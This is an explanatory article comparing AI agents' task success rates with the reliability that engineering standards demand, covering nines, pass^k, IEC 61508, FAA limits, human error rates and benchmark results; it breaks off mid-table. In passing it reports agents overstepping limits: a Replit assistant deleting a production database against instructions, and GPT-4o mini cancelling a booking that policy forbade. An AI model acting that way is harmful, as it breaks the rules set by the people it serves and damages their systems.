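# AI agents' success rates compared with the reliability that engineering demands

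## What a nine is and how an agent's success is counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a company's order database, together with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. The agent works through a task in steps and may take a different route and reach a different result each time it runs.

Developers usually report an agent's performance as the percentage of tasks it completes, which on realistic work is mostly between 50% and 95%. Engineers who build aircraft controls or chemical plants describe their systems by how rarely they fail, and aim for rates from about one failure in a thousand to one in a billion. The gap between these rates affects which jobs an agent can take over. Success percentages are a poor measure of that gap because 95% and 99.9% look close, even though the first means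 fifty times as many failures.

### The scale of nines

Engineers get round this by counting nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the general definition for a success probability p:

number of nines = −log10(1 − p)

The quantity 1 − p is the failure rate, so each added nine means ten times fewer failures.

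| Success rate | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 99.9999999% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 9 |

An "order of magnitude" here means one nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate. The distance from 95% to 99.9% is 1.7 nines. From 50% to one failure in a billion it is 8.7 nines, which means failing 500 million times less often. On this scale, raising an agent's success rate from 99% to 99.9% is a bigger improvement (one nine) than raising it from 50% to 90% (0.7 of a nine), even though it adds less than one percentage point instead of forty.

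Everyday usage is looser than the formula. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, calls 99.95% "three and a half nines", but the formula gives 3.3.

"Every single nine is the same amount of work," says the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom the engineer Nikhil Mungel quotes in a guest post on VentureBeat. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the handbook, says that one increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before it. These are rules of thumb from people who have built such systems, and they disagree, but under both, each nine is at least as hard to add as the last.

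### What counts as a success

An agent's success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt and how the tester grades it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with fixed inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The grader should check the outcome, which is the state of the world after the attempt. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

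*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, is built on this principle. A second language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, the grader checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. This method is fast and objective, but it can err both ways. An agent may pass after skipping a confirmation that the company's policy requires, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic also reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor to the test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer.

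A few misgraded tasks hardly matter at success rates around 80%, but they matter a great deal at much higher rates. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the tasks, a flawless agent scores 99%, so the test can't show whether an agent has reached a third nine (99.9%).

The simplest summary of the results is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. It depends on both the agent and the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another, where the harder task makes up three quarters of the work. Its pass@1 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. If the proportions were swapped, the same agent would score 65%. Reliability engineers call the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in use its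 operational profile. A failure rate has a definite meaning only when that profile is specified.

### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Because an agent can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday at the identical task, researchers run each task several times. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. For a single task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, and with attempts that do not influence one another:

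pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. When k = 1, both measures equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k can make a poor agent look excellent. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker points out that a twenty-sided die, where rolling one particular number counts as passing, has a pass@100 of 99.4%, or more than two nines, even though it passes only 5% of the time. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human waiting for the answer. Programming often comes close to meeting these conditions, since automatic tests can pick the one working solution out of many. A company handling refunds, however, gets one attempt per customer and needs every attempt to succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for that kind of work.

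Nobody knows p for a real task, so it has to come from a sample. Suppose a tester runs a task n times and sees c successes. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the ratio is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain nothing but successes. With ten runs, eight successes and k = 3, it is 56/120, or 47%.

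Cubing the observed success rate of 8/10 gives 51%. This shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, as Milletarì and Kundu show, because it in effect draws runs with replacement and can count the same successful run more than once. The matching estimator for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and the corresponding shortcut underestimates pass@k, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). When the number of runs per task equals k, the estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time, which is how the benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines pass^k.

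A short run of successes doesn't show that an agent always succeeds. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimate of 100% for every k up to ten, but an agent with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in all ten runs about 60% of the time.

### Two agents with the same score

Imagine two agents that both have a pass@1 of 80%. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

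| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.9997% | 17% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A's chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, while repetition doesn't change agent B's result. Accuracy alone can't distinguish such agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of how researchers usually evaluate agents.

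Which agent is better depends on whether an employer can predict its failures or check its output. An employer who can work out which tasks agent B solves can give it only those, on which it never fails, and keep the others for people. Agent A has no such safe range, since it may fail at any task on any day. But if there is a trustworthy check on the output, agent A becomes more useful, because it eventually solves every task with repeated attempts.

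Real agents succeed more often on some tasks than on others, so pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Its pass@1 is 70%, and cubing that gives 34%, but its true pass^3 is the average of 0.9 cubed and 0.5 cubed, which is 43%. The true figure is never below the one calculated from pass@1, because an average of powers is at least as large as the power of the average. It also cannot exceed pass@1. A published pass@1 of 80% alone is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 17% to 80%.

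### Long tasks

Similarly, if a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. A ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only about 35% of the time if each step is 90% reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the probability of success falls below 50% at the 69th step.

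When failures are rare, a task of n steps fails about n times as often as a single step, so making a task ten times longer lowers its reliability by about one nine. For a hundred-step task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step must succeed 99.999% of the time.

All of this assumes independence, meaning that the chance of getting a step right is the same whatever happened earlier, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) directly tests this assumption by having agents make long sequences of calls to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed separate segments of the work 94.9% of the time on average. The product rule predicts a success rate of about 35% over twenty segments in a row, but the model achieved 72.7%.

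Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final segment and the earlier results that later segments depend on, so some mistakes along the way aren't counted. The rest probably arises because a model that handles the early segments in a given simulated setting tends to handle the later ones too. As with agent B, this clustering of successes means that more runs succeed from start to finish than the average success rate per step would suggest.

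Failures also cluster. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports two sets of runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with overall success rates of 51% and 32%. Among runs where the first error came early, the rates were 3% and 6%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, since hard tasks produce both early errors and final failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes outcomes as split between runs that go well and runs that go badly wrong. The formula p^n helps show why long tasks are demanding, but it is a poor substitute for measuring success on the long task itself.

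### Three quantities called reliability

Telephone and cloud companies that advertise "five nines" usually mean availability, the share of time a service is working. Google's *Availability Table* allows a service with 99.9% availability 8.76 hours of downtime a year. At 99.999%, the allowance is about five minutes a year, or 26 seconds in a 30-day month according to Google Cloud. Google prefers to count requests, because a global service is almost never entirely down. With a target of 99.99%, a system that receives 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them.

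Measuring availability by requests brings it closer to pass@1, but it still doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A service can respond promptly to every request and get a fifth of the answers wrong. Running an agent on a cloud platform with five nines of availability therefore doesn't make the agent's work that reliable.

Safety engineers count only dangerous failures, those that could injure people or do serious damage. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, they state the chance of failure per demand, meaning each time the equipment is needed. For equipment that works continuously, they state the expected number of failures per hour. Converting between a rate per task and a rate per hour requires knowing how many tasks are done in an hour. An agent that performs ten tasks an hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure on each,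 has an expected rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

Safety and availability can conflict. Google's handbook describes a hypothetical contacts application that might sometimes fail to load profile pictures, or might show one user's private contacts to another. For the second fault, it recommends taking the whole service down during the repair, which sacrifices availability to stop the harm.

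Agent benchmarks measure correct results per task, and pass@1 weighs all failures equally, so a badly formatted answer counts as much as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Under pass-or-fail scoring, that would count as one failed task. An agent that stopped halfway and asked a person for help would also fail, although in many workplaces that would have been the safest choice.

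Comparing pass@1 directly with a safety limit exaggerates the gap, because only some failures are dangerous. If a share d of failures is dangerous, the agent has −log10(d) more nines against dangerous failure than for task success. For example, an agent with a 95% success rate has 1.3 nines for task success. If one in fifty of its failures is dangerous, it fails dangerously once in a thousand tasks, which is three nines. If half are dangerous, it has only 1.6 nines against dangerous failure.

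A benchmark that records only pass or fail can't be used to estimate d. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score separately how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results. They also keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a fairly high average.

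## The failure rates that standards demand and that people achieve

Safety engineers list the ways a plant or aircraft could hurt someone and set a separate limit on the failure rate for each, stricter where the harm would be worse. Rabanser and colleagues draw on two such schemes in their work on AI agents: the industrial standard IEC 61508 and the rules for airliners.

### The four safety integrity levels

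IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery, chemical plants, trains and medical equipment from harming people. A typical system has sensors that notice a dangerous condition, such as rising pressure, a computer that decides to act, and a valve or brake that carries out the decision. The standard sorts the functions of these systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the permitted range for each:

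| Level | Failures per demand, for functions needed once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The two columns match when a system faces about one demand a year. At that rate, a SIL 4 shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands fails dangerously about once in 88 million hours. This is 1.1 × 10^-8 failures per hour, roughly the upper limit for SIL 4 in the right-hand column.

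AI researchers sometimes misstate the requirement for SIL 4, the top level. Rabanser and colleagues give it as a dangerous-failure probability below 10^-5, but that is the bottom of the band, and the limit is 10^-4. The error makes the standard look ten times stricter than it is.

SIL 1, the lowest level, allows a function that is rarely needed to fail almost one time in ten. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks fails one time in twenty, which is within that limit. But an agent that handles requests all day would have to meet the limits in the right-hand column, where even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of nonstop running.

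SIL 1 can be so lenient because a safety function is one of several layers of protection. Rausand lists others: the ordinary control system, alarms that an operator answers, relief valves, fire walls and evacuation plans. Suppose the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once every ten years. A shutdown system that fails one time in ten reduces the expected explosions to one every 100 years, and adding a relief valve that fails one time in a hundred reduces them to one every 10,000 years. This calculation is valid only if nothing can disable both layers at once.

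The standard also limits the SIL a single device can reach, based on its safe failure fraction, the share of its random hardware failures that are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics. A complex subsystem with a fraction below 60% can't support any SIL without a backup. Even at 99% or more, a subsystem without a backup can reach only SIL 3.

### Where one in a billion comes from

For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the limit to the severity of the failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five classes of failure, of which the mildest, "no safety effect", carries no limit. The others are:

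| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

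The limits are approximate. The FAA doesn't ask manufacturers to prove the figure for minor failures. For the two most severe classes, it may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are imprecise.

The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

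10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

*System Design and Analysis*, the equivalent guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, states that the figure of one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily".

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none of these failures is expected to happen in the life of the fleet, the limit for each failure is again about 10^-9 per hour. Fleets are now larger than this calculation assumes. If 5,000 aircraft flew the same hours each, a hundred possible failures, each exactly at the limit, would produce about fifty catastrophes. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it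 have proved acceptably safe, and says that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

The accident rate that airlines achieve is a different quantity because it covers every cause, including weather and pilots. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. At an assumed 2.5 hours per flight, that is about 7 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per hour. This is about 14 times lower than the rate the Concorde engineers started from, though they counted "severe" accidents, which may not be quite the same as fatal ones. It is about 70 times higher than the limit for any one catastrophic failure.

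Nuclear regulators also work backwards from a goal. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* gives the example of no release of radioactivity in 10,000 years of operation. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, and every failed shutdown led to a release, the shutdown system could fail at most once in 10,000 demands, which is four nines of reliability. Online services commonly promise three to five nines of availability, but availability measures outages, most of which hurt nobody.

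### Targets for functions, built from weaker parts

The limit of 10^-9 applies to a failure of the aircraft, such as losing all control of the rudder. Manufacturers reach it by combining parts that are each much less reliable. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having failed unnoticed, and the other component fails once in a million flight hours. The chance of losing both is 10^-3 × 10^-6, or 10^-9 per hour.

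Nines add up like this only if the two failures are independent. The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A shared power supply, leaking fluid or a mistake in the specification can each make failures dependent. It would be hard to show that two agents built on the same language model fail independently.

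An agent's success rate describes a single component, while the 10^-9 figure applies to a whole aircraft function, including its backups. It is fairer to compare the agent's rate with the reliability a component needs for its place in the design. In the FAA's example, a component with only three nines is reliable enough to serve as the backup.

### Software has no failure rate of its own

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, but they can't do this for a new program, which doesn't wear out and makes the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise. Rausand calls this kind of failure systematic. It has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design or the way people build and use the system. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in software after testing. The FAA says exhaustive testing of complex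 systems may be impossible because nobody can work out all their possible states.

Aviation therefore regulates how carefully people develop software. The industry's guideline, DO-178C, consists of objectives, activities that meet them and descriptions of the evidence required, according to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*. Software levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The previous version, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D, none of which was a failure probability. People independent of the development team had to carry out some of the objectives.

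Under one Level A objective, the tests that developers write from the requirements must thoroughly exercise the branching decisions in the code. Rushby explains that, besides catching bugs, this forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A language model has no such line-by-line requirements, so its developers couldn't meet the objective.

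IEC 61508 makes a similar division. The failure rates in its bands cover random hardware failures, according to the software company itemis, while each level adds requirements for the development process to address faults in specifications and software.

Rushby sees a puzzle here. Regulators demand lower failure rates for more dangerous functions, but all that developers supply is more evidence that the code is correct. Why should that make failures rarer? The answer he favours comes from work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Evidence of correctness raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Since perfect software never fails,

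P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure, if not perfect)

If assessors are 99.9% confident that a program is perfect, its chance of failing on a demand is at most one in a thousand, even if an imperfect version would fail every time. Careful development can therefore support a claim of a low failure rate without millions of hours of observed operation.

The argument doesn't help show that today's agents are reliable. An agent that fails one task in twenty is certainly imperfect, so the first factor, the probability of imperfection, is 1 and only the measured failure rate is left. Its developers have to show its reliability by counting failures, which is slow and expensive at high reliability.

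Perfection is also a higher standard than meeting the written requirements, since the requirements may be wrong. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software, working as its designers had specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

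### How often people err

Agents mostly take over work from people, so human error rates are often a more useful comparison than the failure limits set for machines. Aviation is little help in finding those rates, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics. Instead, pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge whether a crew would notice a warning and have time to respond. If so, the safety analysis counts the response as successful; otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

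The FAA publishes rates for some events that involve crews. Airliners exceed their maximum operating speed on about two flights in a thousand, abort a take-off on about 1.5 in 10,000 and stall on about five in 100 million. Not all of these events are crew errors, since a gust can push an aircraft over its speed limit and aborting a take-off is often the right decision.

Nuclear safety analysts estimate the probability of human error as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The best-known method, THERP, comes from a 1983 handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. THERP's estimates are a 0.1% chance that an operator misreads a digital display and a 0.3% chance that an operator skips an item in a long written procedure with boxes to tick. Analysts using THERP assume that one control-room team in ten will still not have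 worked out what has gone wrong ten minutes into an emergency, but only one in a thousand after thirty minutes.

HEART, a quicker method that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams published in 1986, starts from the type of task:

| Type of task in HEART | Nominal chance of error |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex, requiring a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
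| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid | 2% |
| Changing a system's state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar, well designed, done many times by a motivated and trained person | 0.04% |

The analyst then multiplies this figure to account for bad conditions. A severe shortage of time to notice and correct errors multiplies it by up to 11, which would raise the 0.3% for a checked procedure to 3.3%.

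Much of this rests on expert judgement. In 1996, Barry Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and a third method by asking thirty analysts to estimate error rates known from records. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The figures are therefore accurate to within about one nine either way, which is enough to distinguish 10% from 0.04% but not 1% from 3%.

Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) counted errors directly by checking 4,481 prescriptions in fifty American pharmacies. They found 77 dispensing errors, a rate of 1.7%, and judged five of them clinically important, or about one prescription in 900. The pharmacists therefore achieved 1.8 nines of reliability in filling prescriptions correctly and almost three in avoiding clinically important errors.

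Errors are more common when nurses give patients medicine. Barker and colleagues (2002) observed nurses in 36 American hospitals and nursing homes and found errors in 19% of doses, though the most common error was giving a dose at the wrong time. They considered 7% of the errors potentially harmful. Typing is much more reliable. In a meta-analysis of clinical research data, Garza and colleagues found that about 0.3% of values were wrong when one person entered them, and half as many when two people entered them separately. When staff first had to find the values in medical records, the error rate was more than 6%.

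The error rate for typing is per value entered, while an agent's failure rate is per task, which may involve dozens of actions. Suppose a clerk takes thirty actions to process a claim and has a 0.3% chance of a slip on each. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.997^30, or 8.6%, which is comparable with agents' failure rates. The clerk will notice and correct some slips, so fewer than 8.6% of claims will end up wrong, but the per-action rate doesn't show how many fewer.

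People achieve around three nines (99.9%) on single familiar actions and often fewer than one (90%) on complex tasks, so they also fall short of five or nine nines. Aircraft and power stations are much more reliable than the people who run them because designers expect mistakes and add warnings, backups and safety margins.

### Is the comparison a category mistake?

Agents arguably shouldn't be compared with engineered systems at all. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, cites an international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, also at Princeton, argue that this kind of definition needs three things that agents lack.

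The classical reliability formula assumes a clear definition of failure, but an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, or produce something that looks acceptable while breaking an unwritten rule. The formula also assumes a known operational profile, but agents meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Finally, it assumes fixed operating conditions, and an agent's conditions shift as the surrounding software, the data and the users' behaviour change. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that these assumptions don't hold for agents, and they offer their own metrics as a working substitute.

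Their argument is right about agents in general. Without a specified task, a failure rate for GPT-5.5 is as meaningless as a failure rate for steel. The argument is much weaker for one agent doing one job. A shop that uses an agent for refunds, for example, can define which refunds are wrong, take the mix of requests from its own records, and keep the same version of the model until it has tested the next.

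Aviation also had to develop these definitions. Manufacturers examine each of an aircraft's functions to decide what counts as a failure and how severe it is. They calculate failure rates for an "average flight", whose length and profile they estimate from experience with similar aircraft. The FAA supplies standard probabilities for outside conditions, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance per flight of a headwind above 25 knots at take-off or landing. This work took decades, and some of it, such as the figure of a hundred catastrophic failures, was guesswork that proved sound.

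The objection still holds for an agent that browses the open web for anyone who asks. Its users can't list its tasks, and some of the pages it reads may come from people who want it to fail, so a rate measured last month may not apply next month.

Engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones, and agents' failures also fit badly into either group. An agent may succeed and fail at the same task on different runs, so its failures look random, like those of a worn valve. But replacing the agent with an identical copy doesn't fix the problem, as replacing the valve would. Somebody has to change the model, its instructions or its tools, as with a systematic failure. Engineers can't apply the hardware figures in IEC 61508 to an agent, and a developer can't satisfy the software rules by tracing each behaviour to a requirement.

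Rabanser and colleagues still favor engineering standards. They argue that agents will eventually need formal definitions of failure, exposure and operating conditions, and that measurement should continue in the meantime. Software reliability engineering began the same way, with people counting defects before they had a theory.

### Converting an agent's rate into failures per hour

The assumptions become visible when one tries to put an agent on the engineers' scale. Imagine an agent that completes 95% of its tasks and does six an hour, and suppose that one failure in fifty is dangerous. Then

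dangerous failures per hour = tasks per hour × failure rate × dangerous share

= 6 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.006

The agent's failure rate is one dangerous failure in 167 hours, or about one a week if it runs continuously. That is 600 times the most lenient limit in IEC 61508 for a function in continuous use, which is 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour.

Only the 95% comes from a benchmark. The table shows how the result changes with the other two inputs:

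| Dangerous share of failures | 1 task an hour | 60 tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.025 per hour | 1.5 per hour |
| 1 in 50 | 0.001 per hour | 0.06 per hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 per hour | 0.003 per hour |

The failure rate is 30,000 times as high in the worst case as in the best, a difference of 4.5 nines, although the agent's pass@1 is the same in every case. Even in the best case, the failure rate is five times the SIL 1 limit.

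Counting by the hour also penalises speed. An agent that works ten times faster has ten times as many failures per hour, even if it does each task just as well. Aviation has the same difficulty. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics are given per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and it prefers hours because they best reflect how long people are exposed to the risk. But where a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA has manufacturers calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the flight's length. A limit per task would apply the same method to agents. The agent in the example has one dangerous failure per thousand tasks, so it would miss a limit of 10^-5 per task by two nines and a limit of 10^-9 by six.

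The calculation also assumes that the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as the job and that nobody catches a failure before it does harm. Failures don't have to be independent, because the expected number is the same whether they come singly or in clusters. The failure rate must also be stable. The FAA has manufacturers use the constant rate that a component has after its early defects have shown up and before it wears out, but an agent's rate can jump when its supplier changes the model.

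Some failures keep doing harm until someone notices them. Suppose each dangerous failure leaves a wrong setting in a database and staff take 100 hours to find it. At 0.006 new errors an hour, the database contains 0.6 wrong settings on average at any moment. The FAA requires the same sort of calculation for hidden faults. One method it accepts is for the manufacturer to show that a fault's hourly rate multiplied by the hours it could stay hidden is no more than 1 in 1,000.

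The severity of the failures has to match as well. By aviation's definitions, a wrong refund has no safety effect, and aviation sets no limit on how often failures of that class may occur. Nothing in the standards implies that a refund agent needs nine nines of reliability, or even three. The shop has to set its own limit based on what wrong refunds cost. Researchers at Princeton University draw a related distinction between automation and augmentation. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for an agent whose work a person reviews, but not for one that acts alone.

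The comparison still holds despite these doubts for an agent that can seriously injure people and works continuously without other protection. The result varies by four or five nines depending on the inputs, too much to justify quoting the gap to a tenth of a nine. But an agent with a 95% success rate fails to meet even the SIL 1 limit under every choice of inputs in the table, and the limit for a catastrophic failure is four nines stricter.

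Comparing agents with people takes fewer assumptions than comparing them with engineering standards, provided that both do the same tasks and are graded the same way. Their failure rates don't have to be converted to hours, and an unusual mix of tasks affects both. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time may already be more reliable than a person on complex work, for which HEART gives a human error rate of about one in six. At filling prescriptions, though, it would make about three times as many mistakes as pharmacists, who were wrong 1.7% of the time.

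## Experiments that run agents repeatedly on the same tasks

The 95% success rate in those conversions was an assumption. To measure how often agents fail, and whether they fail at the same tasks each time, researchers have them repeat identical tasks in a simulated workplace. On most kinds of work, the best agents in these experiments have less than one nine of reliability, meaning they succeed less than 90% of the time.

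### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, the customer-service test from 2024, set the pattern for many of these experiments. The agent gets a policy manual and tools for looking up and changing a shop's orders or an airline's bookings. Over several messages it has to work out what the simulated customer wants, decide whether the policy allows it, and make the right changes to the database. On the shop tasks, the best agents of the time succeeded in all eight of eight runs on less than a quarter of the tasks, according to theworkingprototype, in *Build for reliability*.

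The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026) gives an example in which a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, booked more than 24 hours ago without insurance, and the airline's policy forbids it. In one run, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini cited the rule and refused. In another, it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to AI models at many hosting companies, continuously runs the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, on the models it offers.

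In late November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's table with a score of 80.0%. Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.2%, according to a copy of the table that names it. Of the 141 entries, 39 were within five percentage points of the top score. One of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 77.9% and cost 1.5 cents per task, compared with 39 cents for GPT-5.1.

When such different models get almost the same score, the test is probably limiting some of their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that plays the customer, sometimes ends the conversation too early or gives away its hidden instructions. Scoring is also all or nothing. In one run, an agent correctly downgraded five business-class bookings to economy but failed the whole task because it told the customer that this had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. Other tasks are too easy to pass, because an agent that does nothing succeeds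 when the right response is to refuse. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare hosting companies, because the same model can score differently depending on who runs it.

τ²-bench also has a telecom part, in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone or internet problem and the customer has tools to operate too. Agents do far better there. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 99.3%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, and GPT-5.4 has 98.9%. A success rate of 99.3% is 2.2 nines, while 80% on the airline tasks is 0.7. Both are simulated customer service, yet agents fail almost thirty times as often in one as in the other.

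### The Princeton experiment

Repeating a task unchanged is a mild test, since real customers word the same request in different ways and real databases sometimes fail to respond. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also changed the conditions in their study, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

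The team took its tasks from two benchmarks: 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each GAIA question has one short factual answer that the agent has to find by searching the web, opening files or running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The team left out the other airline tasks because their answer keys contained errors.

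| Part of the experiment | What Rabanser and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Ran each task five times without changing it |
| Rewording | Had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences |
| Faults | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a timeout, server error or similar fault |
| Changed formats | Altered date formats, field names and the layout of the data |
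| Confidence | Asked the agent after each task how sure it was, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules |

The team set the models' temperature to zero where possible. Temperature controls how much chance goes into choosing each word, and at zero a model always picks the most likely one. The results still varied. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the team left those models on their default settings.

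The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the procedure that Rabanser and colleagues describe, a fault can clear on any of three retries, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of cases, so only about one call in fifty fails for good.

### The consistency score is not a success rate

To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, Rabanser and colleagues calculate its outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, the task scores

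(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

| How the agent performs | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every task every time | 0% | 1.00 |
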